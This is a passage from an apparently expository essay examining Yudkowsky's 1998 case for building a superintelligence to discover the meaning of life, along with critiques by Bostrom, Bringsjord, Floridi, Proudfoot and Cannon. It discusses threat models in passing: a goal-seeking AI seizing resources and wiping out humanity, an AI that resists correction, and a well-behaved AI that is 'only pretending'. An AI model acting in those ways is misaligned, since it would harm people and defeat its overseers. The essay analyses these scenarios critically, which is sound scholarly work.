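The second step is valid, but little follows from it, as an example with numbers shows. Suppose that if anything matters, the right outcome is worth 1, human extinction is worth 0, and carrying on without superintelligence is worth 0.3. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a superintelligence either finds out what is right and does it, with probability *p*, or kills everyone. If nothing matters, building and carrying on have the same value, which we can set at 0. If *q* is the probability that anything matters, building is worth *q* × *p* and carrying on is worth *q* × 0.3.

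| Chance that something matters (*q*) | Chance that the mind does right (*p*) | Value of building | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Building is the better choice when *p* is 60% and the worse one when *p* is 20%, however likely it is that nothing matters. The break-even point is 30%, because carrying on has a value of 0.3. So a person can fully accept the second step and still have no reason to build, because the choice depends on *p*, which the second step doesn't include.

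Yudkowsky estimated that probability in a post of 4 December 1998. He put the chance that the Singularity is a good thing at 98% if meaning and reality exist, and at about 92% overall. These figures imply that he was about 94% sure that something mattered, so ignoring the 6% chance that nothing did hardly changed his conclusion. He wanted the Singularity because he was almost certain that it would turn out well.

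The table also leaves out anything worse than extinction, which Yudkowsky himself feared. When Bostrom proposed building a concern for human survival into the machine, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" keeping people alive for unthinkable lengths of time, unable to change themselves or even relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death. If an outcome like that is worth −1 and has a 10% chance of happening, *p* has to exceed 0.4 before building is the better choice. He used the example against Bostrom's plan, but a machine built to look for the correct morality could also make a mistake and enforce it for ever.

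### One morality for every mind

The argument assumes that either nothing matters or one morality binds every mind. Dubrovsky objected at once that there might be several moralities, each depending on the observer, and that a person could still do wrong by the one that applied to them. Yudkowsky answered "True", but said he saw no such scenario that was both as plausible as his own and a strong reason against the Singularity.

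Killing may be wrong for creatures like us even if no fact about the universe would make it wrong for a machine. Human extinction would then be a catastrophe by the only standard that applies to us, so this possibility has to stay in the calculation. Let *u* be the chance that there is a universal morality, given that something matters. Suppose that if there is a universal morality, the superintelligence has a 90% chance of doing right. If morality is only human, suppose that the machine looks for a universal one, finds nothing and does something fatal to us. Building it is then worth 0.9 × *u*, which is more than 0.3 only if *u* is more than one third.

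In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, and expected a superintelligence that became certain of this to shut down. In a mailing-list post that December, he described such a shutdown as "fail-safe". Humanity would carry on as before, having lost nothing by trying. But that is true only if the machine does no damage while it searches for meaning. A machine that doesn't yet know its goal has a reason to collect computers and energy, which are useful for almost any goal, and it might use up the planet before concluding that life has no meaning.

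He defended a universal morality by arguing that, if none existed, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if one did. The same reasoning would permit someone who wanted their children to live to act on that wish instead.

Bostrom also objected that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning had something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky replied with a parody in which a believer in a flat Earth argues that "real" and "true" are human words too. The parody shows that people can be wrong about what their words refer to, but not that "good" refers to something that would motivate every mind. Doctors were wrong about health when they bled their patients, but health still depends on how human bodies work, and it wouldn't motivate a being with no interest in humans.

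In January 1999, Yudkowsky tried defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choices, or would at least rule out some choices as wrong. This definition makes it impossible for a superintelligence to do wrong, even by turning everybody into paperclips, but only by changing what "wrong" means.

### A mind that looks for the answer and obeys it

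Even a universal morality would help only if the superintelligence looked for it and then obeyed it. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence guarantees neither. Bostrom already thought in 1998 that a superintelligence's makers would have to give it strong moral drives to make it obey, though he granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad. Yudkowsky wanted the makers to program it to seek correct answers instead of "a particular set of answers".

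His reason was that he expected any goals the programmers imposed to decay. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that a mind which keeps redesigning itself will eventually reach a stage at which an arbitrary goal lapses, and that the goal won't come back because nothing justified it in the first place, whereas goals with a rational basis would. He gave an 85% chance that there is some level of intelligence beyond which a mind is certain to end up with the rational goals.

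The reasoning treats goals as if they were beliefs. Evidence can correct a false belief about the weather, and a mind that forgets a true one can learn it again. But the desire to make paperclips doesn't conflict with any fact about the world, so learning more doesn't weaken it. A desire to find the correct morality could also be lost when a mind is redesigned, as easily as any other desire.

It is also unclear how the machine would begin. Yudkowsky's first step was to start with no goals, but a mind with no goals has no reason to calculate which action is best or to act on the result. If programmers build it to calculate and act, they have given it something to pursue. By March 1999, Yudkowsky had separated his design from the idea of objective morality. The AI would merely assume that one option in each choice was "most correct". That assumption still leaves open what would make an option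 correct, and the AI would need some standard of correctness to act on it.

Dubrovsky raised a related difficulty when he asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the unknown values were positive. If we know nothing about the goal, it is as likely to be to empty the universe of life as to fill it. Every action that serves one possible goal then obstructs another that is just as likely, so the only thing worth doing is finding out more. Yudkowsky answered that it would be good for a superintelligence to find out which was the case "and act on it". But an argument for building a machine that can tell us what matters isn't an argument for letting it act on the answer. If people received the answer first, they could at least examine it before deciding whether to carry it out.

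Yudkowsky's only reason for expecting the machine to do right was that "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do." Dan Fabulich doubted that it could even discover what was right. Yudkowsky had said he wanted to get outside all the competing moral systems and choose the real answer, and Fabulich objected that "just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent."

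### Moral ignorance and the option of waiting

The third step of the argument is that we don't know what matters. Bostrom replied on the list that this is false. He wrote that probably everyone reading knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could all write down many similar truths. If it is also good that people now alive survive, then it matters how and when a superintelligence arrives. Bostrom felt pretty sure that if delaying the Singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it, waiting would be right.

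Yudkowsky conceded that the whole argument would fail if its premise, that we don't know what is right, were false. But he stood by the premise, and said he didn't know that torture for fun was wrong. He was at least 90% sure that it wasn't right, and would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". For practical purposes that is moral knowledge, since people make most of their serious decisions with less certainty than that.

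He also didn't always stick to his claim that he had no idea what is good. Two days later, he thought Bostrom's wish to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans was as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". He couldn't be that certain without some idea of what is good.

Waiting can be the best choice even for someone who thinks building now is better than never building. Suppose *p* is 0.5 today and a year of safety work would raise it to 0.7, with a 2% chance that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for building now and 0.3 for never building.

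Yudkowsky accepted the principle behind this sum. He wrote that he didn't care morally when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so, and that improving the chance of reaching it mattered far more than reaching it sooner. He based his case for haste on the fear of superweapons that he later wrote into the *Principles*, not on the meaning of life. He said his main reason for building an AI was "to beat the nanotechnologists".

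He had no such answer to the possibility that superintelligences wouldn't be bound by morality. He told Bostrom that this would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

### Pascal's wager

On the day Yudkowsky posted his argument, Emmanuel Charpentier asked on the same list how it differed from Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal had argued that it is reasonable to bet on God. In Charpentier's version, a believer goes to heaven if the Christian God exists and loses nothing if God does not exist, while an unbeliever risks hell.

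*On Rescher On Pascal's Wager* sets out the calculation with a cost added. If the bet costs *B* and the chance that God exists is *p*, the expected return is ∞ × *p* − *B* × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The return on betting against God is little or nothing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* admits that putting Pascal into the language of modern decision theory is somewhat anachronistic. He left the argument on two sheets of paper covered in corrections and insertions.)

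Pascal and Yudkowsky both faced a question they couldn't settle, and both chose to act on the possibility with more at stake. But Pascal needs an infinite reward, because belief requires sacrifices even if there is no God, as the subscriber Lee Daniel Crocker pointed out during the discussion. Yudkowsky doesn't need an infinite reward, because if nothing matters, what a bet sacrifices doesn't matter either. In this respect his argument is better. It doesn't imply that a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. For the same reason, he can't ignore the chance of success as long as it is above zero, as Pascal did.

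A larger difference is that Pascal stakes his own life and can stop going to Mass if he changes his mind, while whoever builds a superintelligence stakes everybody's life and may get no chance to reconsider. Within days, on 6 December, Charpentier complained that some people wanted to play "their lives, and ours, on a singularity bet", and said he didn't like it at all.

The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one might reward Catholics while another punishes them. A subscriber called Zenarchy, listing the wager's hidden assumptions, added that God might regard a calculated belief as blasphemous cunning. If rival gods offer infinite rewards for opposite behaviour, the size of the reward is no longer a reason to prefer either behaviour. Yudkowsky himself used a stronger form of this reply, arguing that other systems with infinite payoffs need fewer assumptions than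 Christianity, are therefore more probable, and cancel the wager out.

A superintelligence might likewise have any of a great many goals. But the objection works differently here, because the values in Yudkowsky's argument are finite, so rival goals lower *p* without cancelling anything. If ten goals were equally likely and only one of them was good for us, *p* would be 0.1, well short of the 0.3 needed. Yudkowsky could avoid this only by insisting that all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goal, which is the equivalent of saying that there is only one god.

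Engineers may also be able to influence which goal the machine has, whereas Pascal couldn't affect which god existed. So the objection is strong against building a mind and hoping for the best, but much weaker if its makers know how to choose its goals.

Paul Hughes, arguing with Yudkowsky on the list, compared letting the Singularity consume him with being absorbed by the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that assimilates other species. He accepted that this might bring an infinite reward, but so might becoming more intelligent on his own terms, so he preferred the path on which he was more likely to go on existing. His argument counts against defending the gamble on the grounds that the prize is unlimited, because there may be slower routes to the same prize.

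### How Yudkowsky gave the argument up

Yudkowsky abandoned the argument in stages. In a message from September 2000, he divided his own ethics into two cases, one for an objective morality and one for a subjective morality. He now thought programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if life turned out to have no meaning, so he was no longer ignoring the possibility that there is no universal morality. In the same message, he resolved to write something about Friendly AI.

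The result was *Creating Friendly AI*, a document of nearly 280 pages that Yudkowsky published in 2001. It marks "relinquishment" with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus among the policies it considers, so he still wasn't asking anyone to stop developing AI. By January 2002, he was telling a newcomer that the new work had made the meaning-of-life FAQ "a bit obsolete".

But designing for benevolence was still only a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls reasoning in 2001 that if one AI design might turn out to be friendly and another certainly would, it made sense to build the second, just to be sure. He was unsure then whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible.

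He was persuaded by a science fiction story he never finished, about a physical effect that made a chosen event happen by constraining everything before it. If C had to happen, then B, which leads to C, had to happen, and so did A, which leads to B. The effect wasn't intelligent and had no goals. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, which produces complicated organisms without foresight. With this third example, he saw that all three were optimization processes. He describes such a process as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

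An AI of this kind takes in information through its sensors and uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to. It scores each predicted outcome using a rule called a utility function, then takes the action whose outcome scores highest. No part of this process checks whether the outcome is worth having, so with a different utility function the machine would pursue a different outcome just as skilfully.

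Yudkowsky then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997, which was supposed to work out the meaning of life for itself. He decided that, as far as the design was coherent at all, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". It would "definitely" have wiped out humanity, to no purpose. He had missed this for six years, so he realised it in about 2003, although he says he is unsure of the dates. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if humanity knew more and thought better. By then he considered "superintelligence" a misleading word and preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process".

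Some readers of the 2008 essay thought Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. He gave the example of a program that switches for ever between two states, A and B, and so can't be trying to reach either. Another commenter replied that the program could be maximising the amount of switching. Roko answered that if a utility function can score whole histories, and not just states of the world, then everything maximises some utility function and the description tells us nothing. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't maximise expected utility, but said the insight stood.

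Roko's objection stands, but like the orthogonality thesis, it is only a claim about what is possible. It leaves open whether the AI systems companies actually build will be optimization processes of this kind.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky's explanation of his error in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* has several parts, some more convincing than others. He says he thought of utility as a kind of stuff, so that a meaningless life contained none of it. He points out that the case would drop out of the decision just as well if everything had a utility of 100. This is true, because only differences in utility affect a choice. But for the same reason, thinking of utility as stuff didn't harm his argument, so it didn't cause his error.

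He also says he imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind able to work it out. That was a mistake, as even a committed moral realist can agree, since there may be moral truths that some minds know and ignore.

The most useful part is how he protected the argument from criticism. Once he had shown that he could leave out the case where life is meaningless, he felt no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. He was good at refuting other people, but he set an easier test for his own views, asking only whether he was allowed to believe them, while he asked whether he was forced to believe views he disliked. When critics said that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, he classed morality with consciousness and existence as problems too hard for humans, and so treated his own confusion as another reason to build a superintelligence. He concludes that you can't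 make clever plans to work around the holes in your understanding. Even someone who expects superintelligence to go well can accept this.

His stronger conclusion is that a best guess is never good enough, because nature has an "astronomically high standard" with no allowances. But people often succeed with best guesses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, which was safe because they could watch their patients and stop. Whether AI developers could also stop depends on how suddenly a superintelligence would arrive and whether it would let anyone correct it. Yudkowsky came to think they would get no second attempt, which is a major reason for his later pessimism.

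A reader who disagrees with him about second attempts can still reject his 1998 argument. Someone far more hopeful than MIRI is today, who puts the chance of success at 60%, should still wait if a few years of work would raise it to 80%, as long as the chance of some other disaster in those years is below 25%.

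## Is confidence in a good outcome a kind of faith?

In 1998, Yudkowsky was 98% sure that the Singularity would be good if anything mattered at all. He thought he had reasons, and he later denied that the *Principles* were articles of faith. But Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued in detail that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith, without adequate support from reason or evidence. Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

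### The test for fideism

Bringsjord and colleagues begin with events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if knowing about it would make rational people change their beliefs and behaviour substantially. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can see yet, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past and the immediate future. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection, although they don't claim that the Singularity is supernatural. They define the Singularity as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people.

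They recognise three standards for believing in such an event:

- Rationalism. The believer needs a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable.
- Empiricism. The believer needs to have perceived the event or being directly, perhaps with some valid reasoning added.
- Fideism. People ought to believe despite having little or no evidence, so that every argument for the belief has at least one premise no better than even.

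They grade premises on a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A rational person wouldn't bet for or against a claim at the scale's midpoint. The levels above that rise from "probable" to "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". It is certain that 1 = 1, but only evident that there is a cup in front of you, because you might be hallucinating. They conclude that whoever believes in the Singularity is a fideist if the case for it meets neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard.

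That last step needs more support. A commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary. Most Singularitarians think they need evidence and have it, so at worst they are mistaken rather than fideists.

The definition had also become looser by 2012. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, described fideists as people who would believe something with no evidence, or even because the evidence was against it. Under the 2012 chapter's definition, someone whose argument has one premise with a 50% probability counts as a fideist, as does Kierkegaard, who recommended believing contradictions. The chapter calls the first kind of fideist "timid", but it dismisses both timid and brave fideists.

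### Chalmers's premises

The argument they test is Good's, in the form that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

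Bringsjord and colleagues accept that the argument is valid but dispute that its first premise is certain. They appeal to infinite-time Turing machines, hypothetical computers more powerful than any ordinary one. They argue that it is logically possible for human minds to have such powers and AI programs to lack them, in which case AI would never reach human level. They add that this view of the mind hasn't been ruled out beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves reasonable doubt about the premise.

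The premise was not evident in 2012 either, since what people could see of computers suggested the opposite. A sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to converse, and no machine could program as well as a mediocre novice.

They turn last to the word "probable". They argue that AI began, in a sense, with Aristotle's work on logic and had still not got very far more than two thousand years later. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument", and offer another. They say that anyone who claims machines will probably exceed human intelligence should be able to say what the difference would consist in, but they searched the Singularitarians' writings for such an account and found none. Speed alone wouldn't count, because we wouldn't be very impressed by aliens who played perfect chess only because their hardware was fast enough to run an algorithm we already know.

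The point about certainty is correct but matters little, because Chalmers never claimed certainty. He qualifies his premises with "before long", by which he means within centuries, and "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Bringsjord and colleagues left both out. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", which is "probable" on Chisholm's scale.

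His reasons were that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation that behaved as the brain does would be human-level AI. A critic can reject any of these steps, but a person who accepts them isn't relying on faith.

The rationalist standard is also flawed, because it can be too generous. Suppose each of the three premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it. Each is probable, so the argument meets the standard. But the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Each would need a probability of about 80% for the argument alone to make superintelligence more likely than not. Sorting people into rationalists, empiricists and fideists hides this problem. Asking how probable they think the conclusion is, and why, would be more useful.

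### The replies by Vinge and Anissimov

In one of the two replies printed with the chapter, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for new technology can rarely run the experiments a scientist would want. Instead, they draw up several scenarios and watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that would show which one is coming true. They don't need to believe in any of the scenarios to do this, so the charge of fideism doesn't apply to them.

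Vinge also had an answer to the complaint that nobody had said what superhuman intelligence would be. If a machine could pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that judges took it for a person, running it much faster would produce what he called "weak superhumanity". A mind that did a year of a physicist's thinking in an afternoon would be enormously powerful, even if Bringsjord and colleagues would say that it was only faster, not more intelligent.

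He even defended a little faith, writing that without some fideism among entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures, but we would also "lose or postpone many wonderful innovations". That defence is reasonable for most companies, whose failures mainly hurt people who chose to invest, but it is a poor one for a project whose failure could kill people who had no part in it.

In the other reply, the futurist Michael Anissimov said the whole critique comes down to the idea that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Most cognitive scientists think that intelligence is a collection of fuzzy algorithms, and the Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. If both are right, an ordinary computer can be intelligent. Anissimov compared the contrary view to the old belief that humans aren't animals.

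Anissimov was right that the mathematical part of the critique needs this idea, but he ignored the part about AI's poor record, which doesn't. Bringsjord had used the same idea in a separate commentary on Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers gave stronger objections in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Mice, apes and Einstein may all be within the range of ordinary computation, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of it. And if some natural process gives the brain greater powers than a Turing machine, engineers may be able to build the same process into an AI, so human-level AI might be possible even if Bringsjord is right about the mind.

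### The programming milestone in 2026

The chapter's best evidence was AI's record, but that evidence is now out of date. Bringsjord and colleagues had said that no machine could take a mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory course. No human could pass this test if it were taken literally, because no program can compute some of these functions. A fair test would use only the introductory functions, and Vinge thought that version sounded feasible with the computers of 2012.

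Today's AI models solve beginners' exercises in seconds and do a lot of professional programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reported that Claude had translated a project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. No one would now say that a toddler converses better than a machine.

If AI's failure at these tasks counted against the first premise in 2012, its success has to count in the premise's favour now. The other two premises are still forecasts, since AI's ability to write software doesn't guarantee that it will design minds far beyond our own. But people who expect superintelligence can now cite evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues themselves asked for, so their expectation is hard to describe as faith.

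### Applying the test to goodness

Bringsjord and colleagues tested only the belief that very intelligent machines will arrive. In a footnote, they set aside the other events people associate with the Singularity, and they never asked whether the machines would be good. The belief that the machines would be good also concerns something weighty, unseen and distant in time, and it does much worse on their test.

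Nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves until one exists, so anyone who believes it would be benevolent needs an argument. The argument from moral truth depends on internalism, which only a minority of specialists favoured in the survey that Dung cites. If we go by expert opinion, that premise is probably false, and believing the argument's conclusion is fideism as the chapter defines it.

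Someone can instead expect a good outcome because they think developers will learn to make AI safe. Today's models provide evidence for this belief and, as in the AISI test, against it. Applying that evidence to a superintelligence requires a guess, which may be a bad one, but new evidence can change it.

The young Yudkowsky mostly made mistakes rather than leaps of faith. He came closest to fideism when he proposed building a superintelligence to find out whether morality would bind it, because he admitted he lacked the evidence and was prepared to go ahead anyway.

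### Comparisons with religion

Other critics have directly compared Singularitarians to religious believers. In the 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi mocked both a "Church of Singularitarians" and a "Church of AItheists", who insist that true AI is impossible. He thought both were wrong. An earlier version of the essay, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (Floridi, 2015), lists three Singularitarian dogmas: that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that our generation must either prevent it or make sure it is benign. Floridi calls Singularitarianism irrefutable, "like all views based on faith".

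A Singularitarian who gives a date is easy to refute. As Chalmers records, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021, and both were wrong. Floridi complains that believers prefer dates close enough to worry about but too distant to be disproved in their lifetime, which is true of some of them. He made a testable prediction about AI himself, which proved correct. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018.

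The belief that intelligence brings goodness is much harder to refute. Whenever an AI behaves badly, a believer can say that it wasn't intelligent enough yet. They can keep saying this until there is a superintelligence, and by then it may be too late to learn from the answer.

In the same volume as Bringsjord's chapter, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises people, including Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, who expect future machines to bring the dead back to life as software. Proudfoot asks why a superintelligence would do this. Tipler answers that the machines will need total knowledge to survive, and so will have to reconstruct us. He also argues that they will feel an obligation to us, because "honor thy father and mother" is a universal moral principle, and that the Omega Point, a final state of the universe that he identifies with God, will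 resurrect us because it loves us.

Proudfoot calls this last claim "unjustified anthropomorphism". She also replies that our survival doesn't depend on knowing how our primeval ancestors behaved, and that if machines really wanted total knowledge, they would simulate the worst human lives as well as the pleasant ones. She adds that they might feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

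These objections apply to anyone who counts on a machine's gratitude, but they were stronger in 2012. Developers now train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, so it isn't obviously a mistake to expect it to pick up something like our attitudes. But people have written about revenge and conquest as well as gratitude, and a system that can describe gratitude need not feel it or act on it.

Bostrom has written a letter from an imagined posthuman, who tells us that its life holds a beauty and joy that we "cannot fathom". Proudfoot compares this to the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who said much the same about the bliss of the world to come. If only posthumans can understand the joy, Proudfoot argues, the promise has little content for us. This seems right about bliss but not about the Singularitarians' other hopes, such as curing cancer, which everybody understands.

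The likeness to religion may not show that any of these beliefs are false. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief in transcendently intelligent machines to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the apocalypse. The novelist Charlie Stross traced Extropian ideas to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian. A LessWrong commenter replied by asking whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity may work as a therapy for the fear of death, but adds in a footnote that this doesn't show the idea is false.

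The likeness to faith can still undermine other people's optimism as evidence. Suppose that 40% of people would be hopeful about superintelligence if it were going to be good, and that 40% would also be hopeful if it were going to be a disaster, because they fear death. Then we learn nothing about which it will be from the fact that somebody is hopeful. However many clever people expect a wonderful future, only their arguments can give us a reason to expect one.

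Some features that critics find religious are also faults in their own right. Kurzweil thinks that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could preserve after death. Yet he admits that if somebody copied his pattern while he was alive, the copy wouldn't be him. Proudfoot points out that this contradicts his theory, and that he keeps the theory anyway. She quotes Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems to our understanding to be false. A physicist who kept a theory despite such a contradiction would deserve the same criticism.

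### Lincoln Cannon's New God Argument

Some people are happy to use the word "faith". In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Lincoln Cannon (2011), then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, responded to a magazine article that denied that the Singularity was a religion. He agreed that many people, religious and secular, have blind faith that the Singularity will turn out well, and said that he speaks against this. The faith he recommends is a practical trust that takes account of our ignorance and of how far we can shape the future. People with this kind of faith work to reduce the risks instead of waiting for a happy ending.

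Cannon also has a formal argument that moves from trust in humanity's future to belief in God. In the version given by Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument Version 3.2*, it starts from what he calls the Faith Assumption, that humanity will not become extinct before it evolves into "superintelligent posthumanity". He admits that this may be false, but thinks we may have practical or moral reasons to behave as if it is true. The next part, the Compassion Argument, has two more premises:

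1. At least one of three things is true. Humanity will probably become extinct first, or posthumanity probably won't have more decentralised destructive capacity than we do, or posthumanity will probably be more compassionate than we are.
2. Posthumanity probably will have more decentralised destructive capacity.
3. So, given the Faith Assumption, posthumanity will probably be more compassionate than we are.

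One argument for expecting a good outcome is that more and more people will be able to do terrible damage, so a civilisation that doesn't become kinder will stagnate or destroy itself. If we assume ours will survive, we should expect it to become kinder. Cannon reasons the same way in the Creation Argument. Posthumans would probably create many worlds that emulate their own past. We are unlikely to be the first to do this, so posthumans probably created our world. Since some religions would call a compassionate creator "God", Cannon concludes that trust in our own potential may entail faith in God.

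The step from power to compassion is the weakest, because a civilisation full of dangerous weapons could also survive through fear of retaliation or defences good enough to stop most attacks. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures where destructive power spreads widely, humanity might die out in 50, survive in 25 because people become kinder, and survive in 25 because everyone fears retaliation. The Faith Assumption removes the 50 futures where humanity dies out, but among those that remain, greater compassion is no more likely than fear.

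Cannon narrowed the argument by adding the word "decentralised", because highly centralised power might not require compassion, although he thinks this is unlikely to arise. But this is the case that worries people about superintelligence. A single AI far stronger than everybody else would have nobody to fear and wouldn't need anybody's cooperation. Even among many powerful beings, compassion that developed because they could hurt one another might not extend to humans, who couldn't hurt them.

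The Faith Assumption also leaves out the main danger. If an AI wiped us out, humanity would have become extinct without evolving into anything, so we can't use the argument to predict how such an AI would behave. Assuming that humanity will survive can be sensible for many purposes, but not for deciding whether to build something that might kill us. A driver can plan dinner on the assumption that she will get home, but she can't use that assumption to decide whether to overtake on a blind bend, because whether she gets home depends partly on that decision.

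Even if every step of Cannon's argument worked, it would show that compassionate posthumans probably created our world, which contains smallpox and famine. If their compassion allowed those, we can't infer that a compassionate superintelligence would treat us well.

### Can pessimists face the same charge?

Human extinction caused by a superintelligence is as weighty, unseen and far off as a happy ending, so people who expect it face the same test. Floridi already includes them, since two of his three dogmas concern the danger. In the newspaper article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he discussed Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He wrote that Hawking was right, but that the same was true of the appearance of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

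The joke depends on superintelligence being about as likely as the Horsemen. In 2015, Floridi thought that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he has since described AI as successful agency without intelligence. But a machine that could outwit us in practice would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. Floridi also grants, without argument, that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence did arrive, which is the main point on which optimists and pessimists disagree.

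Pessimists need an argument too, because the orthogonality thesis shows only that a bad superintelligence is possible. To expect extinction, they also have to think that developers will fail to give the machine the goals they intend, that the machine will do better by removing us than by leaving us alone, and that nobody will be able to stop it. If each of these has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 51%, which is a terrible risk but far from a certainty.

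A pessimist can reply that the good outcome is the one that needs several things to go right, and apply the same calculation to it. If developers must choose good goals, build them into the machine, and keep them intact as it improves itself, an 80% chance of each gives a 51% chance of success. Which calculation to use depends on what a superintelligence would do if its makers got its goals slightly wrong. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so anyone who is 99% sure of either outcome is claiming more than the arguments can support.

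Pessimists have a better answer to the charge of anthropomorphism. A machine that hates us or longs to rule is as human a character as Tipler's loving Omega Point, but the usual argument that machines would cause our extinction assumes only a machine that has a use for the planet's resources and doesn't care what happens to us.

They are more vulnerable to the charge that nothing could refute them. A determined pessimist can say that every well-behaved AI is either too weak to be dangerous or only pretending. For this reason, the philosopher John Danaher has compared some pessimists to theists who say that God may have reasons we can't see for permitting evil. An optimist who says that every badly behaved AI is too stupid to be good has the same problem. It would help both to follow Vinge's advice and say now which behaviour, in which systems, would change their minds.

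But the two sides don't need the same degree of confidence. People can argue for waiting without being sure of extinction, while anyone who wants to build a superintelligence immediately has to be fairly sure that it will go well or that waiting would be worse.

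## Can anyone reason about what follows a singularity?

Hope and fear about superintelligence both depend on predictions, and some people deny that anyone can make them. The event horizon view, which comes from Vinge, holds that humans cannot foresee what happens after a singularity. It is named after the boundary around a black hole, which no light from inside can cross. If this view is right, optimists and pessimists are arguing about something neither can know.

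### Vinge's "opaque wall"

Vinge encountered the problem as a novelist. In a passage from his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, reproduced in Leggiere's *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998), he recalls trying to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought this happened whenever people considered creating minds greater than their own, and that the best a writer could do was creep up to the edge of the abyss. In the title story, a hacker's mind expands so far that his old human self is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

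By 1993, Vinge believed that other science fiction writers had the same difficulty and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds arrived. Vinge described the Singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded". He later explained that he had borrowed the word from physics and mathematics, where it can mark the point where a smooth, simple model fails and something more complicated has to replace it. Unlike Worley, Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite.

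In his 1993 paper, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of the dog's life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no. His point was that a superhuman mind might be better than ours in kind, not just faster. The comparison also suggests a limit on foresight. If a dog couldn't understand a mortgage after a thousand years of thought, we might not understand a superintelligence's plans however long we thought about them.

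### A weak reading and a strong one

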